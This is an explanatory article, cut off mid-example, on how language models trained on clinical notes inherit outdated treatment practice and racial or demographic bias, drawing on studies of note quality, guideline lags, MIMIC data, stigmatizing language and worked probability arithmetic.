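# How language models trained on clinical records reproduce bias and outdated practice

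## Clinical notes, guidelines and the models that learn from them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Hospitals and clinics use these models to draft visit notes, discharge summaries, letters and treatment plans. Some were trained on past patients' notes, and many take a patient's existing notes as input when drafting new ones. Those notes record care that medicine has since abandoned and describe patients differently by race or sex for no medical reason, and a model can reproduce both.

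Three questions are easily confused: whether the generated text departs from some standard, whether the departure came from the records or from somewhere else, and whether it changes what happens to a patient. A study that answers one of these questions often does not answer the others.

### What a clinical note records

A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes about a patient, such as a progress note on a ward or a discharge summary at the end of a stay. It is stored in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that also holds test results, orders and diagnoses. *A human centered design approach to define and measure documentation quality* lists several purposes for notes: tracking the patient's health, supporting billing, communication between professionals and supplying data on the quality of care. The record is also a legal document. Clinicians therefore write notes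 for the billing office and possibly a court as well as for the next doctor.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared the notes from 49 primary care visits at US Veterans Affairs clinics with transcripts of video recordings. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients raised, and nearly half contained something the reviewers could not verify from the transcript. Notes covered a psychosocial problem 92% of the time when the clinician brought it up, but 45% of the time when the patient did. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency medicine trainees through 180 encounters. They could corroborate 53.2% of the body systems that the trainees documented examining and 38.5% of the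 groups of symptoms they documented asking about. Both samples are small, and an observer can miss a quick examination, but a note is still better evidence of what a clinician chose to write down than of what happened during the visit.

Much of the text in clinical notes is copied from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system, counting a word as a duplicate if it fell in a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all words (50.1%) were duplicates, and nearly half of that copied text came from a different author. In common note types, the share of duplicates rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this not to laziness but to software that requires a new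 document for every encounter, which makes copying the main way to keep an important fact where somebody will see it. But mistakes are copied too, and after enough copies nobody can correct them all.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, measured errors in notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. One reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes by resident physicians against orders, medication records and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions, and most were in the assessment and plan, where the doctor interprets the case and sets out what to do. About one error in nine was an outdated statement. For example, one note still said the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, after the team had restarted it. Only outdated statements became more common as the share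 of copied text rose, so they are the errors most closely tied to copying in this study.

Notes also often omit why a patient did *not* get a treatment. Guidelines strongly recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with diseased arteries. *Using deep learning-based natural language processing to identify reasons for statin nonuse* (Sarraju, Coquet and colleagues, 2022) identified 21,508 such patients at Stanford who had neither a statin prescription nor a listed statin allergy. For 81.7% of them, no note up to a month after diagnosis mentioned statins. Among 1,000 nonusers whose notes did, the reasons included patient preference (15%), muscle side effects (14%) and the clinician's view that cholesterol was under control or needed another test first (17%). The guideline does not accept that last reason. For most of these untreated patients, the notes give a model no explanation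 to learn from.

### Guidelines, and good reasons to depart from them

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a professional or public body publishes after reviewing the evidence. According to Cardwell, Quigley and colleagues (2026), in *Processes for updating guidelines*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and two large American bodies say that guidelines need updating every five years, while Ireland's national committee advises three. However, *Updated recommendations* compared old and new versions of nine NICE guidelines and found a median gap of 7.2 years. Meanwhile, *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites research in which about a fifth of recommendations were out of date within three years. Some bodies now keep "living" guidelines, revising individual recommendations as new evidence arrives.

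Clinicians then take even longer to change their practice. For heart attacks and related conditions, *Closing the Guideline Gap* (Reddy, Danford and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two years from the pivotal trials to the guideline, and sixteen years from those trials to 90% uptake in practice. If other fields are similar, a hospital's archive will contain records of both the old and new treatments for more than a decade, with the old one in the majority for part of that time.

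Guideline concordance means agreement between a recommendation and the guideline in force for that patient, place and date. The date can determine whether a treatment decision is concordant. *Adherence to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Hospitalized Older People with Heart Failure* (Raijmann, Haverkamp and colleagues, 2025) studied 60 patients aged 70 or over who were admitted to a Dutch hospital between May 2022 and September 2023. In August 2023, during the study period, the European Society of Cardiology extended its recommendation for one class of drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, to patients with a milder loss of pumping strength. A doctor who left the drug out for such a patient would have departed from the recommendations in September 2023 but not in June.

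Departing from a guideline can also be the right decision. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* uses the textbook example of a heart attack patient who should get aspirin under the standard but is allergic to it. NICE words its advice according to the strength of the evidence, using "offer" where the evidence of benefit is clear and strong and "consider" where it is less certain. NICE also states that applying its recommendations "is not mandatory" and does not override decisions that suit the individual, in a standard statement reprinted by the ME Association, a patient charity, in *NICE Guideline > Professional Responsibility*.

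In the Dutch study, only 18% of the patients with a clearly weakened heart left hospital on all four recommended groups of drugs. Doctors recorded side effects, poor kidney function and short life expectancy as reasons for departing from the recommendations, and nearly a quarter of all the patients died within three months. At the three-month check, doctors had recorded no reason for 28% of the departures. A recorded reason can also conflict with the guideline. *Guideline Concordance and Documentation of Allopurinol Initiation Across Clinical Specialties* reports that only 14.9% of 707 prescriptions for the gout drug allopurinol matched the guideline. Almost half of the 707 prescriptions went to patients with high uric acid and no symptoms, which doctors had recorded as the reason for prescribing but the guideline did not support.

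A count of departures from guidelines in old clinical notes includes cases of both sound judgment and neglect, and the notes often don't contain enough information to tell them apart.

### How the models learn

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer's software runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Over billions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and the habits of the people who wrote the text. When the text is clinical notes, the model learns to predict what clinicians wrote, whether or not it was good medicine.

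Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for one task or institution. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) mentions a team that fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text generator, on dental notes to show that it could help with charting. In prompting, a user or the hospital's software gives the model text, usually instructions and often the patient's notes, and the model generates a continuation. This doesn't change the numbers the model learned in training.

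Language models vary greatly in what they learned from. According to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), a hospital can either use a model pretrained on clinical notes, from scratch or on top of general text, or fine-tune a general model trained mostly on non-clinical text. The University of Florida took the first option with GatorTronGPT, which learned from 82 billion words of the university's clinical text and 195 billion words of general English (*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*). Yang, Chen and colleagues built an earlier Florida model, GatorTron, from 290 million notes written between 2011 and 2021 and some other text (*A large language model for electronic health records*, 2022). GatorTron learned by filling in hidden words. It analyzes text but does not write it, so bias in models of this kind is only indirect evidence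 about models that generate text.

Few hospitals release their notes, so researchers rely heavily on one collection, MIMIC. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 80 models for medical records and found that most were trained either on small, narrow clinical datasets such as MIMIC-III or on public biomedical text such as PubMed abstracts. MIMIC-III comes from a single Boston hospital. It covers 38,597 adults who entered critical care there between 2001 and 2012, plus newborns up to 2008, and includes progress notes, discharge summaries and imaging reports (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). A later release, MIMIC-IV, supplies more discharge summaries and radiology reports.

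To protect patients' privacy, MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so that every stay falls somewhere between 2100 and 2200. A model trained on these records therefore has no true calendar dates to distinguish care given in 2002 from care given in 2012, though drug names give some hints.

### Two routes from a record to new text

In an invented discharge summary from a European hospital in 2010, the patient is a woman with heart failure and mild symptoms. Her doctor sends her home on a beta-blocker and an ACE inhibitor, an ordinary prescription for the time, and calls her "non-compliant" without recording whether she refused her tablets, forgot them or felt ill on them.

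In the *training route*, a model learns from millions of summaries, including this one. The summary makes the model very slightly more likely to write "beta-blocker and ACE inhibitor" after a description of heart failure, and "non-compliant" after whatever else the doctor wrote about her. One summary has almost no effect. But if thousands share the pattern, the model may suggest the same two drugs, or the same word, years later for a patient it has no notes on, and no one will be able to identify the document responsible.

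In the *input route*, the same woman comes back in 2024 and the hospital's software puts her old summary into the prompt. The model may carry the two drugs and the word "non-compliant" into the new admission note, even if it never trained on a hospital note. A single document is enough to cause this, and anyone can compare the draft with that document.

The two routes therefore need different remedies. Deleting the summary from the prompt stops it from influencing the output for that patient but doesn't change what the model learned in training, and retraining the model doesn't remove a label from tomorrow's prompt. The routes can also reinforce each other. Once a clinician signs the new note, it becomes part of the record, where it may be used to generate the next draft or train a future model. Grattan and colleagues warn that copy-paste errors may contaminate models in this way. A general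 chat model may also have learned outdated advice from old journal articles or web pages, so outdated output does not by itself prove that clinical records were the source.

### What the models write, and how to judge it

The text now includes:

- visit notes, which "AI scribes" draft from a recording of the conversation;
- discharge summaries and other condensed versions of a long record;
- letters to patients, insurers and other doctors;
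- treatment plans, where the model proposes what to do next;
- synthetic records, meaning invented patients or rewritten real notes, for research, teaching and the training of other models.

Synthetic clinical text already exists in large quantities. GatorTronGPT's developers used the model to generate 20 billion words of it and trained further models on that text.

Researchers judge all this against at least five different standards, and results that look contradictory often turn out to rest on different ones.

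- **The source record.** Do the patient's notes support each statement, and did the important facts survive? Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had models rewrite MIMIC notes, then split a sample of originals and rewrites into single facts. Precision is the share of the rewrite's facts that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's facts that survive in the rewrite. On long notes a small Llama model reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.31. Little in its text was unsupported, and more than two thirds of the content was gone. Rewriting in chunks of about 150 words lifted recall to 0.79 and lowered precision to 0.87.
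- **What clinicians did.** This compares the output with the doctor's own note or actual prescription. It is popular because the answer is already on file, but a model can score well by copying bad habits.
- **The current guideline**, with the caveats about dates and justified departures.
- **Real disease frequencies.** If a disease affects men and women about equally, about half of a large batch of invented patients should be women. A single note cannot pass or fail this.
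- **Equal treatment of like cases.** In a counterfactual test, researchers run the same case twice with one feature changed, such as the patient's sex, and compare the outputs. They should match unless the feature matters medically.

When groups of patients fare differently in a model's output, the difference can be compared with the records. If the records show the same difference, the bias is inherited. If they show a smaller difference in the same direction, the model has amplified it. If they show no difference, or one in the opposite direction, the model added the difference seen in its output.

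The standards can give very different results for the woman with heart failure. Suppose the hospital treats her in 2024 and again sends her home on two drugs, without recording why it left out the other two drug groups that the 2021 European guideline recommends. A model drafts the discharge summary and lists the two drugs. The draft matches both the record and what the clinicians did. The treatment may still fall short of the guideline, but this is uncertain because her kidneys might have ruled out one of the missing drugs without anyone writing that down.

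If the model lists all four drugs, the summary matches the guideline but is false, and her family doctor may believe that she already takes two drugs that no one prescribed. If the hospital had asked for a treatment plan instead of a summary, four drugs would probably have been the better answer. If a man with identical notes gets the same two-drug plan as she does, a counterfactual test would not detect a problem, even though both patients may be undertreated.

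## Why a model trained to predict records repeats past practice

A model that learned to predict clinical notes perfectly would reproduce past practice in the same proportions as the notes. The argument fits in one formula:

p(a | x) = Σₜ wₜ(x) · πₜ(a | x)

Here x is the patient as the notes describe them, and a is an action the clinician documents, such as prescribing a drug. πₜ(a | x) is the practice of year t, meaning the share of that year's notes on such patients that record a. wₜ(x) is year t's share of all notes on such patients, so the weights add up to 1. Σₜ means a sum over all years. The total, p(a | x), is the probability the perfectly trained model assigns to a, and is a weighted average of every year's practice.

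A model trained to predict records learns the average of past practice because of how training scores it. For each word in a record, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The average penalty, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for data produced by several experts, where the ideal model is the average of the experts. In a hospital archive, the experts are the clinicians of different years. Real models learn from limited data and only approximate this average.

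### A guideline change in numbers

A hypothetical archive has notes spread evenly over the twelve years from 2008 to 2019. At the start of 2017, the guideline changes from treatment A to treatment B. B appears in 10% of the notes in each year before the change, then in 40% in 2017, 60% in 2018 and 80% in 2019. Across the whole archive, B appears in (9 × 10% + 40% + 60% + 80%) ÷ 12, or 22.5%, of the notes.

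Training pushes the model towards 22.5% and away from current practice. If the model gave B a probability of 80%, the rate at which clinicians used it in 2019, its average penalty on this archive would be 1.30. At 22.5%, the penalty would be 0.53.

What the model writes also depends on how the software uses the probabilities. If it *samples*, or draws at random in proportion to them, B comes up 22.5% of the time. If it always takes the most likely answer, it writes A every time, even though clinicians had reached the point of choosing B 80% of the time. The lag can last a long time. If practice stayed at 80% B and the hospital kept adding notes at the same rate without discarding any, B would not overtake A in the archive until the notes from 2031 were added.

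Most software can be set between these two by adjusting the *temperature*. It usually raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 is plain sampling, and a temperature near 0 gives the most likely answer. At 0.5, B's share falls from 22.5% to about 8%.

A model predicts words rather than treatments, so a less common treatment can be its most likely answer if the more common one has several names. If clinicians wrote the outdated treatment A under four brand names equally often, each name would have a probability of about 19%. Treatment B, always written the same way, would be the most likely answer at 22.5%.

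### Telling the model the date

If every training note carried its date, the model could learn each year's practice separately, and the average over years would disappear from the formula. In the invented archive, the result would depend on the date in the prompt:

| Date given to the model | B when sampling | B when taking the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0% |
| 2017 | 40% | 0% |
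| 2017–2019, as one range | 60% | 100% |
| 2019 | 80% | 100% |

For 2017, the most likely answer is still A, even though the guideline already recommended B that year. Including a date leads the model to predict what clinicians did that year, which may not be what they should have done. The archive has no notes from 2026, so the model would have to extrapolate for that year. Indirect clues can partly substitute for a date. If an undated note mentions a drug that came onto the market in 2018, only the last two years are plausible, and B's share rises to 70%.

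Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested the idea on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each training text, then gave the model fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. The model trained with dates did slightly better than one trained on the same articles without them, scoring 29.6 against 28.1 out of 100 for the years in the training data and 22.2 against 19.8 for the two following years. The undated model often named whoever had been more prominent over the whole training period, as expected from the mixture argument.

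A more drastic design, *TiMoE* (2025), trains a separate expert model on each period's text. To answer a question about a given date, it uses all the experts whose data is no later than that date. This keeps later knowledge out of an answer about 2012, but every earlier expert would still contribute to an answer about 2019. Outdated practice could therefore still influence that answer unless the system gives recent experts more weight.

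Dating is harder with clinical data such as MIMIC, where the dates are disguised. But PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-IV, gives a three-year range for each patient's real date, between 2008 and 2019. A developer could attach that range to the notes. In the invented archive, this would be enough to make B the most likely answer from 2017 onwards.

Typing today's date into the prompt of a finished model is much easier, but it seems to do less. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year a model stated when asked with the year implied by the verb it chose after phrases like "In 2021 there", where "was" implies that 2021 is over and "will" implies that it is still to come. An instruction naming a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials but the verbs in only 1.7%. Choosing a verb tense is very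 different from prescribing, so this only hints that a date in the prompt might also do little to change treatment recommendations. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked about medicine directly, and the models they tested rarely switched recommendations at the right year.

### Two groups of patients

The same arithmetic applies to differences between patients. In a second invented archive, two groups have equally severe pain and no medical reason for different care, but the notes record an offer of pain relief for 55% of one group and 45% of the other.

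A model that samples from its predicted probabilities keeps the 10-point gap, so it inherits the bias. A model that always picks the most likely answer amplifies the gap to 100 points, because everybody in the first group gets an offer and nobody in the second does. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 widens the gap to about 20 points.

This depends on the two rates falling on opposite sides of 50%. If they were 65% and 55%, the most likely answer would be an offer for every patient, and the gap would disappear. Lowering the temperature can therefore worsen a disparity or hide it, and nobody can tell which without knowing the rates. The model also needs some clue to the patient's group, but a name or a mention of an interpreter may be enough.

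A date helps less with the pain-relief gap, because the gap may look much the same in every year of the archive, whereas treatment B became the right answer in a particular year.

### When the likeliest answer beats the clinicians

Predicting what most clinicians do can make a model more accurate than the average clinician. Suppose 40% of clinicians choose the right drug for some condition and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones. A model that samples from these choices is right 40% of the time, the same as the average clinician, while one that always takes the most likely answer is right every time. The second model in effect takes a vote among clinicians, and the right drug wins because each wrong one gets only 10%.

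Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this and tested it on chess. Under their assumptions, a model sampling at temperature 1 can never outperform the best expert in its training data, but a model sampling at a low temperature sometimes can. They trained small language models on the written moves of online games, leaving out players above a set rating. Two of the models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Weak players tend to make different mistakes, so the good move is often the most common one. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

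The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. A vote can cancel errors only when the voters disagree, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to less variety in these games. They did measure less variety in the moves.

If the 60% of clinicians who choose wrongly choose the *same* wrong drug, the most likely answer is wrong every time, and the model does worse than the average clinician. Outdated care is close to this worst case. The clinicians who prescribed treatment A from 2008 to 2016 agreed because a guideline recommended it, so taking their most common choice will not produce B. Nor will taking the most common choice remove a bias that most clinicians share.

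Medical errors probably scatter more on some decisions than on others. A review, *Complementarity of Clinician Judgment and Evidence Based Models in Medical Decision Making*, found that clinicians' pooled judgment was more reliable than that of individual doctors in the studies it covered, but considered the evidence too thin to generalize. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose training on experts' decisions where the experts are consistent, and on observed outcomes elsewhere. They acknowledge that consistency can also come from shared mistakes or biases, and that the data alone can't show whether it does. Finding out requires outside knowledge, such as a guideline or a trial.

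### What general pretraining and preference training change

The formula describes a model trained only on notes. A general model is also trained on textbooks, journal articles, web pages and the guidelines themselves, so its predictions average over kinds of text as well as years. The additional text could make the model more likely to favor B, because some of it states that B has replaced A, or less likely, because it also includes the old guideline and the articles citing it.

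A model's output probably depends on which part of its training text the prompt resembles. A question about the recommended treatment resembles text about guidelines, while a half-finished discharge summary resembles other discharge summaries, so its most probable continuation is whatever doctors usually wrote next. If this is right, a model could name the current treatment when asked and still write the old one into a note.

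Developers then train chat models further, usually starting with fine-tuning on example answers. In *preference training*, people or another model compare answers, and the software makes the preferred kind more probable. In the standard mathematical treatment, ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its rating, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 100%. In the first invented archive, if raters' preference gives B a factor of ten relative to the other answers, B rises from 22.5% to 74%. Any factor above about 3.4 would make B the most likely answer.

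If the raters don't know that the guideline changed, the factor is 1 and the old mixture stays the same. Raters who learned medicine under the old guideline could even shift the mixture further toward the old practice. A rater who sees one note at a time can't detect a 10-point gap between two groups of patients, since either answer may look reasonable for that patient.

Some of what a model learns in pretraining can also survive later training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that when they asked OLMo2, a small open model, what year it was, its answer varied with the wording of the question. After fine-tuning on example answers, it answered 2023 for all ten wordings, but the link between years and verb tenses that it had learned in pretraining remained nearly unchanged.

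Zhang and colleagues left preference training out of their theory. For a chat model, the mixture is therefore a starting point. Later training may have corrected it, but only testing can show whether it did.

### Hospital orders at Stanford

Stanford researchers encountered the problem of old data years before hospitals had chat models. They were building a recommender for hospital orders, which are the medications, laboratory tests and scans that doctors request. Like an online shop's "customers who bought this also bought" feature, it counted which orders appeared together in past patients' records and suggested those that usually accompanied a given order.

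In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (2016), Chen, Goldstein and colleagues tested how much the age of those records mattered. They gave the system the first four hours of each 2013 admission and compared its top ten suggestions with what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. The share of suggestions that matched a real order was 29.8% when the system was trained on data from 2009 and 36.8% when it was trained on data from 2012. Training on all four years from 2009 to 2012 gave 35.4%, slightly worse than 2012 alone, although it used nearly three times as many patients.

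Relevance fell more for some diagnoses than for others. Chen and colleagues compared the orders most associated with each diagnosis in 2009 and 2012, using a score that runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Chemotherapy admissions scored 0.67, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. In 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic, the pneumonia list included influenza tests, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012 antibiotics dominated the list. A model trained on the 2009 records would have kept suggesting the influenza orders after the pandemic ended.

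In a 2017 follow-up, the Stanford group estimated how quickly clinical records lose their value for predicting orders. When the system was trained on one month of records from 2012, 27% of its suggestions for 2013 were correct, compared with 22% when it was trained on all of 2009. Training on four years of records did no better than training on 2012 alone unless the system gave older records less weight. The weighting used a "half-life" of about four months, so a year-old record counted about one eighth as much as a new one.

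Applying the same discount year by year to the invented guideline archive would raise B's share from 22.5% to 77%, close to its 80% share in the final year. But the twelve years of notes would then carry only about as much weight as fourteen months of recent ones. That may be enough for a system that counts pairs of orders, but a language model needs far more text.

These studies examined orders, so the four-month figure may not apply to the text of notes. Copying keeps old sentences in use, so the wording of notes could change more slowly than orders do. Some of the change in orders had nonmedical causes. The hospital replaced one respiratory virus test with another, and roughly a third of the ordering clinicians were new each year. Later work, including *ClinicNet*, which trained neural networks on records from 57,624 Stanford patients, also predicted orders.

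In the follow-up, even the system trained on 2009 data matched doctors' orders more often than the hospital's order sets, the ready-made lists written by the hospital's own experts. The match rate was 22% for the system and 16% for the items on the lists. The test measured agreement with the doctors of 2013, so it can't show whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob", a question raised in Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a summary of the project for general readers.

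### A recorded decision is not the right decision

In machine learning, a *label* is the answer that training treats as correct. In clinical records, the label could be what the doctor did, what the doctor should have done, or what happened to the patient. When a language model trains on notes, the label is what the doctor wrote, which is mostly a record of what the doctor did. Notes seldom record whether the decision was right.

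Suppose a doctor sends a woman with a sudden headache home without a brain scan. The record contains the decision not to scan, but not what the right decision was. The outcome may also be missing, because without a scan nobody knows whether she had a small bleed. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss this as the *selective labels* problem: outcomes are visible only for patients about whom somebody made a particular choice. If doctors scan one group of patients less often, the records will also document fewer missed bleeds for that group.

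A model can predict patients' outcomes well while learning mainly from clinicians' decisions. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. The data included demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges, but no clinical notes. Given one patient who died in hospital and one who did not, the models ranked the one who died as higher risk 89% of the time, close to the performance of published models that used the full record. A first-day charge for an intensive treatment shows that a doctor was already worried, so much of the models' accuracy may come from doctors' judgments about their patients.

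A label based on the patient's outcome still reflects the doctor's decision. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have regained consciousness, in many cases because doctors withdrew or limited life support and the patient died. Researchers building earlier models often labeled such deaths as failures to recover. Shen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment. If doctors rely on its predictions, they may stop treatment for similar patients, and those deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

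A label for the right decision has to come from outside the record, and producing one takes a lot of expert work. In the study by Shen and colleagues, three to five experts reviewed each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers treat these estimates as informed guesses. When they trained their model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known.

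## Hospital notes compared with the models trained on them

If a model learns the average of past notes, any difference in how those notes describe two groups of patients should reappear in the model. Testing this requires measuring both the notes and the model trained on them. Researchers have measured notes often and models less often, and few have compared the two directly.

### How notes describe different patients

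Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 "history and physical" notes for fifteen words and their variants, including "refuse", "agitated", "combative" and "noncompliant". In these notes, a clinician records why a patient came, the medical history and the plan. The notes covered 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center in 2019 and 2020. Because a word search alone would also have counted a "non-compliant balloon", a medical device, the researchers labeled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a classifier to pick out the negative descriptions of patients.

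About 8% of patients had at least one such description. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors, notes on Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of containing one as notes on White patients. When the researchers left out patients with delirium, substance use or mental illness, who might be described this way for medical reasons, the odds ratio rose to 2.88.

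*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found a smaller gap. The study searched 48,651 admission notes written at one academic medical center in 2018 for terms that published guidance and earlier studies had identified as stigmatizing. These terms appeared in 2.5% of notes, and notes on Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain them than notes on White patients, a relative increase of about 27%. The gap was 2.11 points among patients with diabetes and 2.16 among those with a substance use disorder.

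Two further checks support the finding. Differences between individual clinicians explained almost none of the variation, so the pattern did not come from a few people. The neutral alternatives that the guidance recommends showed no racial pattern. The overall rate of 2.5% is less certain because it corresponds to only 1,197 notes, while the paper's word counts list 5,768 uses of "abuse" alone.

Estimates of how often notes express doubt about patients depend heavily on the word list. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked only for terms that question a patient's honesty or reliability, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", and found them in 0.82% of 13 million notes from a health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, which discusses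 traditional medical words such as "denies" and "complains", reports doubt in most of 54,936 admission notes. Both studies found more doubt in notes on Black patients than in notes on White patients. In the study by Beach and colleagues, compared with White patients, the odds were 1.29 times as high for Black patients, about equal for Hispanic patients and 0.85 times as high for Asian patients.

The racial pattern is different in New York's public hospitals. Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes for nine hostile terms, such as "belligerent" and "difficult patient", and found at least one in 93,107 notes (0.6%). The terms were concentrated in certain places:

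- **Setting:** 1.0% of inpatient notes and 0.9% of emergency notes contained one, against 0.1% of outpatient notes.
- **Author:** the rate was 1.7% for social workers, counselors and psychologists, and below 1% for every other profession.
- **Patient:** about 16% of homeless patients and 15% of those with an alcohol or substance use disorder had at least one such note, against 3.1% of all patients.

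White patients had the terms in their notes slightly more often than Black patients (4.7% against 4.1%), and both had them about twice as often as Hispanic patients. After adjustment, the odds were still 1.5 times as high for White patients as for Hispanic patients, and 1.2 times as high for Black patients. Nobody can therefore assume the same racial gap in every hospital's notes. The result doesn't refute the earlier studies, though, because the word list left out "refused" and "noncompliant" and the patients were different.

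Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, found that notes on patients with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, had 2.46 times the odds of containing a negative descriptor compared with notes on other Black patients. The odds were similar to those for patients with opioid use disorder. Wesevich and colleagues suggest that the bias may have more to do with opioid use than with race.

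Some of these words are also accurate, as when a note says that a patient who turned down a scan "refused" it. But Sun and colleagues point out that "noncompliant" can reflect distrust or financial hardship that the note leaves out. A model trained on the notes would learn the association whether or not the word is accurate, and the wording of its output could influence clinicians who later read it.

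These audits examined other notes, so researchers need to examine MIMIC itself to find out what a model trained on it learned.

### Recovering race from notes that don't mention it

Many notes never state the patient's race, and a developer could delete the mentions in those that do. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether deleting these mentions would hide the patient's race. They collected nursing notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 29,807 patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York, all of whom had reported their race as Black or White. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and for Columbia also place names that could reveal race. Then they trained models to predict race from the remaining text.

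Given one Black patient and one White patient, the best model could tell which was which 83% of the time in MIMIC and 78% of the time at Columbia, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the clues were medical conditions that are more common among Black patients and mentioned more often in their notes, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure.

Other clues to a patient's race are harder to justify. The words "pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, although nurses should record these signs for everybody. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses may be missing them on darker skin. Among married women in MIMIC, the notes mentioned a "husband" for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" for 14% and 22%. At Columbia, "demanding" was rare but more common in notes on Black patients (1.2% against 0.5%).

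After the researchers removed the 25 words most predictive of each race, the model still identified the correct race 73% of the time.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers concluded that models can detect race where human experts can't, so a human reviewer might not notice a model relying on it.

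However, this comparison was unfair. The physicians saw ten notes, which the researchers had chosen so that the model was right on four and wrong on four, and its prediction was uncertain on two. The model therefore did no better than chance on those notes either. The physicians also read single notes, whereas the best model used everything the nurses had written during a patient's stay. The study shows that race is hard to guess from one redacted note, but it does not show that physicians would fail with the whole file.

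To see whether the hidden clues could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation using real redacted notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC. They randomly gave half of each group an imaginary condition that called for treatment, invented treatment decisions that favored White patients, and trained a simple statistical model to predict those decisions from the notes and the condition.

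The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients, although no note stated anyone's race. A 10-point gap in the invented treatment decisions led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the model could identify race only imperfectly. Since the researchers had assigned the condition at random and created the bias themselves, they knew where the model's bias came from, which is rarely possible with real treatment decisions.

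Deleting race from the training notes would therefore probably weaken an inherited bias without removing it. The simulated model only made yes-or-no recommendations from word counts, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a model that writes text.

### How masked-word probing works

The other studies examine models descended from BERT, which, like GatorTron, fill in hidden words rather than write notes. This makes them easy to probe. A researcher hides a word in a sentence and reads off the probability the model gives to each word that could fill the gap. To find out whether a model associates diabetes with men, for example, the researcher would proceed as follows (the percentages are invented):

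1. Write a sentence in the style of a clinical note and hide the patient's sex: "45-year-old ___ with a history of diabetes".
2. Read off the probabilities for the gap. Suppose "man" gets 30% and "woman" gets 10%.
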